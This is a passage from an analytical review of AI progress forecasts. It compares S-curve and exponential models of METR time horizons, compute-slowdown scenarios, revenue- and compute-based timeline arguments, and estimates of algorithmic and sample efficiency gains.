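horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. For models without reasoning, the last term is zero. Because the parts multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total growing after the base has flattened. Ge and colleagues estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about the start of July 2026 and then falls below it.

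Ge and colleagues also proved a more general result for several technologies whose contributions multiply, where each follows its own S-curve and the inflection points come at regular intervals. At first all of them grow and the total rises exponentially. As each technology flattens, the total grows at a slower rate, and after the last inflection point it levels off. Progress therefore plateaus only if researchers stop finding new technologies. Ge and colleagues think exponential forecasts depend on an unstated assumption that breakthroughs will keep coming.

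Ge and colleagues present the plateau only as a plausible alternative, but the version of their paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, has a stronger title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Later models soon exceeded the single S-curve. METR's change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about half, so a fair ceiling for the curve would be roughly 5 to 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

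Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the S-curve paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He includes a chart comparing the original forecast with the next model released. He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but says this need not happen at the moment someone analyses it.

The World Energy Outlook's solar power forecasts rank second. Year after year, the World Energy Outlook predicted that new installations would level off, but solar power kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations' birth-rate projections for countries where the rate was falling rank third. The UN repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, but birth rates kept falling as before. Alexander thinks South Korea's birth rate may have levelled out the year before he wrote, while those of Colombia and Chile were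 still falling.

Alexander's examples show that people can call the end of a trend too early many times in a row, but not how often this happens, because he chose only cases where people made this mistake. He also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had a good enough reason to pay for something faster.

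The two-part forecast is harder to test. It was due to diverge from METR's exponential in July 2026, but METR's chart ended in May with Claude Mythos, as Nguyen and Fithian note. The forecast was probably already too low before then. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about 4 hours for February 2026, or 6.5 hours on the newer tasks, about half of what Opus 4.6 achieved. The speed-up at Anthropic is also evidence against the forecast, but it comes from one company and a different index.

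To guess how long a trend will last, Alexander prefers to model what causes it. If the causes are a complete mystery, he falls back on Lindy's Law, which says that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a trend's life. For a trend that has lasted T years,

chance that it ends within s more years = s / (T + s)

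Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. That gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years and an even chance that it lasts at least another seven years.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, T is about 2 and the trend has an even chance of ending within two years. The older trend could outlast it, and growth would then return to a doubling time of about seven months rather than stop. Forecasters also know a fair amount about what drives AI progress, so they can usually do better than Lindy's Law.

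### What happens if compute growth slows

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker attempt this kind of causal model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms.
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute of their own, E. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.
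3. A can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. In the long run, the growth rate of A is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) times the rate of total compute.
5. Time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. For both to be true, a given percentage increase in effective compute must always have produced the same percentage increase in the horizon.

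It follows that

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

with all growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Slower compute growth does its damage twice in this model, because developers have less compute for training and also discover fewer better algorithms.

To check the fifth step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. They found that ten times more training compute was associated with a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families fairly well, but the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. If that reflects a real decline in returns, a compute slowdown would delay progress more. In a version of the model with declining returns, the delay for a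 one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses OpenAI projections in which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests, and AI that completes them 50% of the time arrives about four years later.

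A slowdown delays the stricter target more because more of the distance to it remains when the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away would arrive half a year later than it would without the slowdown, and one ten doublings away would arrive 2.8 years later.

The most important assumption, made in the second step, is that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a software-only feedback loop by assumption. They also tried a version that includes human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But it leaves out AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster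 than those of human staff.

METR judges that AI's help with research explains most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which counts against that assumption. The main prediction is still untested, because the slowdown in OpenAI's projections starts in about 2028.

Faster growth in 2026 also makes the seven-year delay less likely, because that delay depends on the older trend of horizons doubling every seven months. If they instead double every four months, starting from a 16-hour horizon at 50% in March 2026, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% by about the summer of 2028. Most of the progress would come before compute growth slowed, so the slowdown would delay the milestone very little.

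### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. He preferred to extrapolate revenue because no benchmark measures how much of this work AI can do. Remote-capable jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide, so he equated full automation with $20 trillion in annual AI revenue. He then extrapolated the revenue of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips.

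If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at a steady percentage rate, it would reach Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion a year in 7 to 8 years. But Erdil noted that since early 2023 the revenue had grown linearly, with the annual rate rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. He thought this much too pessimistic and favoured a forecast between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

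The table shows how much the size of that fall matters. It starts from $100 billion a year, roughly what buyers spent on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024, and assumes the first doubling takes one year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 7.6 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% (straight line) | 199 |

Erdil says that allowing for any slowdown at all leads to multi-decade timelines. By this calculation, however, a mild slowdown, such as a 10% fall, adds only three or four years, so timelines would reach multiple decades only if the slowdown were fairly sharp.

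Internet companies' revenue is a precedent for a sharp slowdown. It doubled every year on average in the 1990s, reaching $800 billion in 2000, and then its growth slowed about tenfold. Erdil counts at most two more doublings in the quarter-century since, after adjusting for inflation. Anyone who extended the 1990s trend would have been badly wrong, so Alexander's list could have included this case as a mistake in the other direction.

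Erdil also reaches 20 years from an estimate of computing power. He expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the brains of the people they replace. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, about 1/2,000 of his estimate for all human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. The weak point is the assumption that AI needs as much computation as the person it replaces. Erdil defends it by pointing out that AI's cost advantage is shrinking as it takes on harder tasks. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but less than ten times faster at some kinds of online research.

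Erdil also doubts that software alone could speed up progress dramatically, because researchers need experiments and real-world data, and because their job involves much more than writing code. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is far below tenfold, and compute there was growing quickly. METR's finding that models could not design useful AI evaluations also fits his view of research work. However, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next year, and AI was already contributing more to research than Erdil's argument would suggest. His revenue data end in early 2025, and his forecast becomes weaker with each further year that revenue doubles.

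### Ord on the rising cost of further gains

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that developers need ever more compute for each improvement. He starts with the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which relate a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the compute used in training. The loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but they don't change the exponent. Ord accepts that a small fall in loss could still be worth a lot of money.

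Such projections can also look too pessimistic when people find better ways to use existing models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, projected that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version about 90%. Users had already beaten both figures with existing models by the time CSET published them.

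*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) makes an argument more specific to recent progress. It compares two ways of using more compute on a reasoning model: training it for longer with reinforcement learning, or letting it think for longer when it answers. On OpenAI's charts for a mathematics competition, raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute for thinking, but would have taken about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Ord roughly estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times as much reinforcement learning.

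Such increases were cheap at first. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training (the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text), a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. The next millionfold increase would cost about a million times more.

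*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea of a limit. It uses S-curves, which eventually level off, to describe how performance improves with reinforcement learning, based on experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). A ceiling for one training method doesn't imply a ceiling for AI, though, since researchers can change the method.

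The remaining option, longer thinking, makes every use of a model more expensive. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, divided the cost of running a model on a task by the time the task takes a person. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. On tasks at its 1.5-hour horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

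If costs keep rising like this, METR's trend will show what is possible some years before it becomes affordable. Ord calls his evidence moderate. He read the costs off a single METR chart with a small selection of models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high. He also measured how cost rises with task length but did not plot cost against release date.

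*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), from February 2026, predicts that the boost AI progress gets from scaling compute will roughly halve. It expects a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". It also allows that new ways of using compute could keep the long-term trend going as a stack of S-curves.

The small slowdown Ord expected for 2026 has not appeared in measured software ability. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote that her January forecasts for the year's progress in software engineering already felt "much too conservative" a month or so later. The faster pace at Anthropic is also evidence against a slowdown. But Ord had warned that METR's horizons might keep rising because METR pays little attention to cost. His argument is also about compute, and METR does not think compute caused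 Anthropic's speed-up. When a commenter asked whether steady progress through 2026 would mean a new S-curve had begun, Ord replied that developers could still scale up reinforcement learning about a hundredfold. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against his argument. His forecast for 2027 and later is a much better test, especially if METR or the developers publish what each new model costs to run at its full time horizon.

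## How fast training efficiency has improved

Ord's factor of three a year is the usual estimate of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model. It comes mainly from a 2024 study of language models, and other studies give rates from about 1.6x to 60x a year. Much of this spread exists because researchers have used "algorithmic progress" to describe measurements of different things, and the rest comes from limited data. A forecaster also needs to know what produced the gains, because if they came partly from the growth of training runs, they will slow when that growth does.

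### Early measurements on image recognition

Hernandez and Brown found that image recognition came to need 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. There is little doubt about this figure because they trained the later designs themselves, but it applies to one level of accuracy on one test. Efficiency improved faster in translation. Ho and colleagues report that Hernandez and Brown found a 2017 transformer (the design behind today's language models) matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a gain of nearly 4x a year.

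In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how fast training efficiency had improved in image recognition by fitting a statistical model instead of retraining old designs. They found that compute requirements halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5x a year. Epoch AI quotes an 80% interval of 1.8x to 6x for this result. AlexNet's accuracy soon became easy to reach, which may explain part of the difference from the 2020 figure.

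### The estimate for language models

A language model's loss falls as developers give it more parameters and more training text. The formula that Ho and colleagues built on in 2024 is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. The two fractions are the penalties for having too small a model and too little text.

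Better methods should reduce both penalties even if N and D stay the same. Ho and colleagues therefore replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow at yearly rates of α′ and β′ as methods improve. The compute needed for a fixed loss then halves every

ln(2) / (α′ + β′)

years. Suppose a model from 2022 reaches the same loss as one from 2020 with a quarter of the compute. The formula can match both models only if better methods quadrupled effective compute in between, which means a halving time of one year. Fitting the formula makes this comparison for all the models at once.

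Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a long-established text collection. The researchers then compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

The preferred version of the statistical model gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or a 2.7x efficiency gain a year, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.4x to 1.8x a year). Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar central estimate but a much wider interval, from 1.5 months (more than 250x a year) to 17.6 months. Progress looked faster after the start of 2017 than before, but most other cut-off years showed only a slight difference, so the data contain no strong evidence of acceleration.

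The main difficulty is separating the effects of better methods and more compute, since newer models have both. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, reports the economist Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. For example, if developers with little compute tend to have better methods, the estimate will be too high. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

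Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000x, which Ho and colleagues called a naive extrapolation. Their data did not show a saving that large, and they did not claim that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger old one. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so compute still contributed more than methods did.

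### Newer estimates

Most benchmarks last only a year or two before models approach the maximum score, which is too short to measure a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related capability to compute with

C = k × ln(F) + b

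where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data.

The average estimate of k was 0.168, based on families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Capability therefore stays the same if ln(F) falls by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a fixed capability was falling by a factor of about 6 each year.

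This figure depends on only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The generations give estimates of 5x, 4x and 20x a year, with 95% intervals that together run from 1x to 50x. The 20x comes from Llama 3.1, where extra compute improved capability less than in the other two generations, which leaves more of the overall progress to be explained by better methods. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed and were suspicious of the result.

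*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simpler method. Scher chose a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median rate was 16x per year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each line's reliability was 57x, which he rounds to 60x. At these rates, the compute needed halves about every three months and every two months, respectively.

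As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and a version of Qwen3 released about seven and a half months later. The newer model was more capable and took about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. However, it wrote much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run.

The individual lines gave rates from about 2x to 30,000x a year. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that a method with such scattered results was unreliable. He also suspected that two notoriously inefficient models had produced the high estimate. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x. Shah then withdrew that part of his criticism. They still disagreed about how far to trust the method, but Shah accepted that 3x was too low for the kind of progress Scher was measuring.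 Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

A third recent study, *The Price of Progress* by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, measures the cost of running models rather than training them. Scher reports its finding that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by 5x to 10x a year. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, the figure was about 3x a year, which agrees with the 2024 estimate of training efficiency. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the price fell mainly because developers train small, cheap models on the output of ever better large ones. If so, the agreement is largely a coincidence.

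| Study | What became cheaper | Yearly gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Training an image classifier to AlexNet's level | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Training image classifiers | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training language models | 2.7x (1.8–6.4x) | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training leading language models | 6x (1–50x) | About 4.6 months |
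| MIRI, 2025 | Matching a level that an earlier model had reached | 16–60x | 2–3 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Running a model | 3x | About 7.6 months |

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. This differs from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models for a given amount of compute.

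Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. An early example was DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in the efficiency of catching up. But DistilBERT's training relied on BERT, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute, and the method did not extend abilities beyond BERT's. Developers who follow also benefit from knowing that a result is possible and, sometimes, how someone else achieved it.

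Frontier progress is much harder to observe. Measuring how far methods have improved since 2012 would require testing a 2012 method with today's compute, and nobody has run an obsolete method at that scale. Researchers usually train small models with the old method and extrapolate instead. The Rosetta Stone estimate is closer to a frontier rate than Scher's because it follows the leading models and excludes those known to be distilled. But developers often do not disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the data.

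The date of a new milestone depends on frontier progress, whereas catch-up progress helps show how soon others can repeat it. In the earlier example of a milestone that needs a million times more effective compute, assuming that efficiency improves 16x a year instead of 3x would shorten the wait from 5.8 years to 3.4. Using the higher rate would be a mistake if most of the additional efficiency came from copying models that already existed.

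The studies also cover different parts of training. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the newer ones include some gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Anson Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3x a year, without giving its reasoning. If pre-training also improves 3x a year and the two gains multiply, the total is 9x a year.

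Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all of training improves 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He thinks several-fold yearly progress is likely because quite different methods point to it, but he considers the evidence poor. Developers disclose little about post-training compute, and some now tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gain. Longer reasoning also moves some compute from training to use, and none of these training estimates counts that compute.

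### What the gains consist of

An efficiency gain of 10x a year would compound to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. The two models have broadly similar designs, and Anson Ho doubts that the design changes could account for a gain that large. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data and from methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

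Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated the effect of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. In small transformers, they changed components such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the way the model represents word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

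The gains also partly overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the transformer, but the changes together gave only 7.9x. Adding other researchers' estimates for three more improvements raised the total to about 76x:

- A factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token.
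- A factor of 3 for better datasets.
- A factor of 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens.

This is almost 300 times less than 22,000x. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Leaving aside the loss that no model can remove, suppose the old method's loss is a/C^p and the new method's is b/C^q, where C is compute and a, b, p and q are constants. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one:

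saving = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the last factor is 1 and the new method saves the same proportion at every scale. If q is larger, the saving grows as developers use more compute. Early and modern transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the refinements between them save roughly the same proportion at every scale. The transformer had a larger exponent than the LSTM, and in the experiments its advantage rose from 7.9x at a high loss to 29x at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach.

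The other gain that grew with scale came from Chinchilla scaling, named after the model that demonstrated it. Until 2022, the standard advice on dividing compute between parameters and training text led developers to use too little text. Correcting this makes little difference in small training runs but a larger one in big runs.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023:

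| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The total of 3,360x is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, and better data or innovations missing from the study could explain the difference. The yearly rates are further apart than the totals suggest, because 3,360x covers 2012 to 2023 (2.1x a year), while 22,000x covers only 2014 to 2023 (3x a year). For a developer training with just 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 20x, less than the 32x that a decade of Moore's law would give.

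The 72% figure is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues had to project LSTM performance to the scale of 2023, which Anson Ho notes is about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTMs they trained. Few researchers have studied how best to tune large LSTMs, and better tuning could reduce the transformer's advantage. In 2024, Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's contribution at only 7.2x, or about 20% of the gains. But they assumed that switching to the transformer lowered the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so their estimate would have missed most of an advantage that grew with compute. The two studies' estimates are closer for Chinchilla scaling, which the 2024 study put at 2x to 4x.

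Studies that start after the arrival of the transformer find smaller gains, with a larger share coming from data. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer, add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He counts better data and changes that help models read long texts separately. He also argues that software tuned to particular hardware can't keep improving exponentially, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

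Byrnes checked his estimate against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 and takes about $73 of computing to train. GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. He guesses that this drop could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning methods, 2.5x software tuning and 8x better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x, or 1.9x a year. The split is only a plausibility check, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

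Byrnes uses the same accounting to question Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about 4x a year. He suspects that it counts some progress twice. If a company buys more chips than its software can keep busy, engineers may improve the software until the chips are used as fully as before. That work is valuable, but the company's growth in compute already includes its effect. Multiplying that growth by an efficiency figure that also includes the work would overstate effective compute.

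The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a cleaner measurement because the data, target loss and hardware are fixed. Contestants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 in the shortest time. Together with earlier efforts to reproduce GPT-2, the records suggest that better methods alone improved efficiency about 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026. Including gains from better data and better use of it raises the estimate to roughly 2.2x a year, though this adjustment relies on sketchy information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. The contest's founder expects some of the winning tricks not to work in larger models, so even 1.6x may slightly overstate general improvements. But a contest with a fixed model size also cannot detect gains that appear only at larger scales.

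Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and training recipes by training models on different combinations of the two. They used one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by 12x, and better recipes reduced it by 3.7x. Upgrading both reduced it by about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year. That is well below the 44x expected from multiplying the separate gains, even though Patel and Han found that the two were mostly independent.

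They expect data quality to matter less in large models, which have room to learn from a lot of mediocre text. They also point out that many improvements in model design made larger training runs possible without making small ones more efficient, and their experiment captures little of that benefit. Most of their datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, so filtering cannot bring gains indefinitely.

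The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already made a broader case for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He accepted that new methods had recently begun to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning, but thought this too depended partly on data. Reinforcement learning works only if a model can already solve some of the problems it practises on, and better training data had made models good enough to do so.

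These findings are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' 72%. The transformer's large contribution comes from a period starting in 2012, while the studies that attribute more of the gains to data mostly compare models built after the switch to transformers. Data may well have been the larger source of recent gains at small scale. Nobody has published a similar experiment at the scale of a leading model, so how the gains divide at that scale remains a guess.

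### What happens when compute stops growing

Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a measured rate of progress can mislead. Developers train the same kind of modern transformer every year, increasing compute 4.1x each time but never improving the method. Compared with an LSTM, the transformer's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year, because its advantage a little more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

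A forecaster has to measure the threshold and the rate of progress against the same method. Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year compared with LSTMs, but only 1.6x compared with today's transformers. If physical compute grows 3.6x a year, reaching a million times today's effective compute takes 5.8 years by the LSTM measure and 7.9 years by the transformer measure. Both calculations are correct, because "a million times" refers to a different level of ability in each. It would be a mistake to estimate how much compute a milestone would need with today's methods and then assume that efficiency will improve at the LSTM rate.

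The effect on a forecast is larger if compute growth slows. The table again uses the LSTM measure and a millionfold increase in effective compute. One column assumes that efficiency triples every year regardless of compute. The other assumes that new methods and data contribute 1.6x a year, and that the rest of the 3x comes from compute growth and shrinks in proportion as that growth slows. The 1.6x comes from the speedrun and is only illustrative.

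| Growth of physical compute | Years if efficiency gains are independent | Years if they depend partly on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1.5x a year | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| None | 12.6 | 29.4 |

As long as compute grows at its old rate, the two assumptions give the same date, so it's hard to tell from the historical record which is right. If spending levels off and only cheaper chips add compute, the dates differ by almost four years. If compute stops growing altogether, they differ by nearly 17 years.

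Slower growth in compute could also make new methods harder to find. Chinchilla scaling corrected earlier advice that had come from small experiments, and finding the error took many large, expensive training runs. Anson Ho cites an OpenAI researcher's remark that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some methods might make small models worse and help only large ones. Developers with a fixed budget might never discover them.

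Some evidence counts against a strict dependence on compute. Anson Ho, writing in early 2026, observes that abilities had improved over the previous year although training compute had not grown much. He thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up work on data by testing many datasets and keeping whatever improves the model. A new design with a larger exponent than the transformer's could also bring a large gain without more compute, though Gundlach and colleagues find only one such change between 2012 and 2023. If progress depends on rare changes of this kind, a smooth yearly rate is an average over long quiet periods and occasional jumps, and is a poor predictor of progress in any particular five years.

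These findings weaken the case for runaway acceleration in one way and strengthen it in another. Dependence on compute lowers estimates of r, the returns to software research. But those estimates often assume that efficiency improves only 3x a year, and using 10x instead would raise them considerably. After weighing both, Anson Ho came to think a software-driven explosion less likely, but he still gave about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which automated research improves software by five orders of magnitude in a year.

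## Whether AI systems learn from less data than before

Better methods can reduce the compute needed to train a model without helping it learn more from each example. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) separated these effects for image classifiers and found that over 75% of the progress saved compute rather than data. This is unsurprising, because researchers had free labelled pictures but had to pay for computing. For some milestones, however, data is the scarcer input. A robotics company can rent more chips within days, but if it needs a million hours of recordings that don't exist yet, someone has to make them first.

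### Three meanings of sample efficiency

For a language model, sample efficiency usually means how much training text the model needs to reach a given level of performance. The amount of text a developer uses is a poor guide to this, because developers who want a better model usually add more text whether or not the model needs it.

The term can also refer to the number of examples a trained model needs in its prompt to do a new task. Learning from these examples is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. One or two examples are often enough, but a model needs a great deal of training data to develop this ability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. It reports that models trained on so little text could not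 learn reliably from a prompt. It also cites earlier work in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times as much language as a person probably takes in by adulthood.

In reinforcement learning, sample efficiency means how much experience a system needs to learn, such as the number of attempts at a problem or frames of a game. A system can do well by one measure of sample efficiency and badly by another. For example, a model may learn an unfamiliar programming language from a few pages of documentation, but only after training on trillions of words.

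### Reinforcement learning up to 2020

The best long-run measurements come from games and simulated robots. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, collected published training curves, which plot a system's score against the amount of experience it has had. Dorner chose a fixed score on each task and defined sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples a system needed to reach that score. Dorner then fitted an exponential to the best results available at each publication date.

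| Tasks | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Equivalent yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3x |
| Simulated robots, given exact positions and speeds | 5–24 months | 1.4–5.3x |
| Simulated robots, given only images | 4–9 months | 2.5–8x |

The ranges are wide because the rate depends on the task and the target score. On Atari, efficiency doubled every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, an early system from 2015, and every 18 months when the target was the score of C51, a stronger system. Progress nearly stopped in 2016, and by 2020 nobody had beaten the 2018 record for efficiency on the full set of games.

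Leading systems used more experience even as they became more efficient. The most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase, or from about 39 days of play to nearly 48 years. The paper gives the earlier figure in hours, but its frame counts imply days. Dorner estimated that about half the progress in Atari scores came from using more experience, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

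Some of the measured gain came from researchers starting to care about data efficiency. In 2019 and 2020, they retuned Rainbow, a system from 2017, to update its network more often for each frame of play. This made it more than ten times as data-efficient on a subset of the games, but one version used 32 times as much compute per frame. Early systems might also have learned from less data if anyone had tuned them this way, so Dorner's trend may overstate how much the methods improved.

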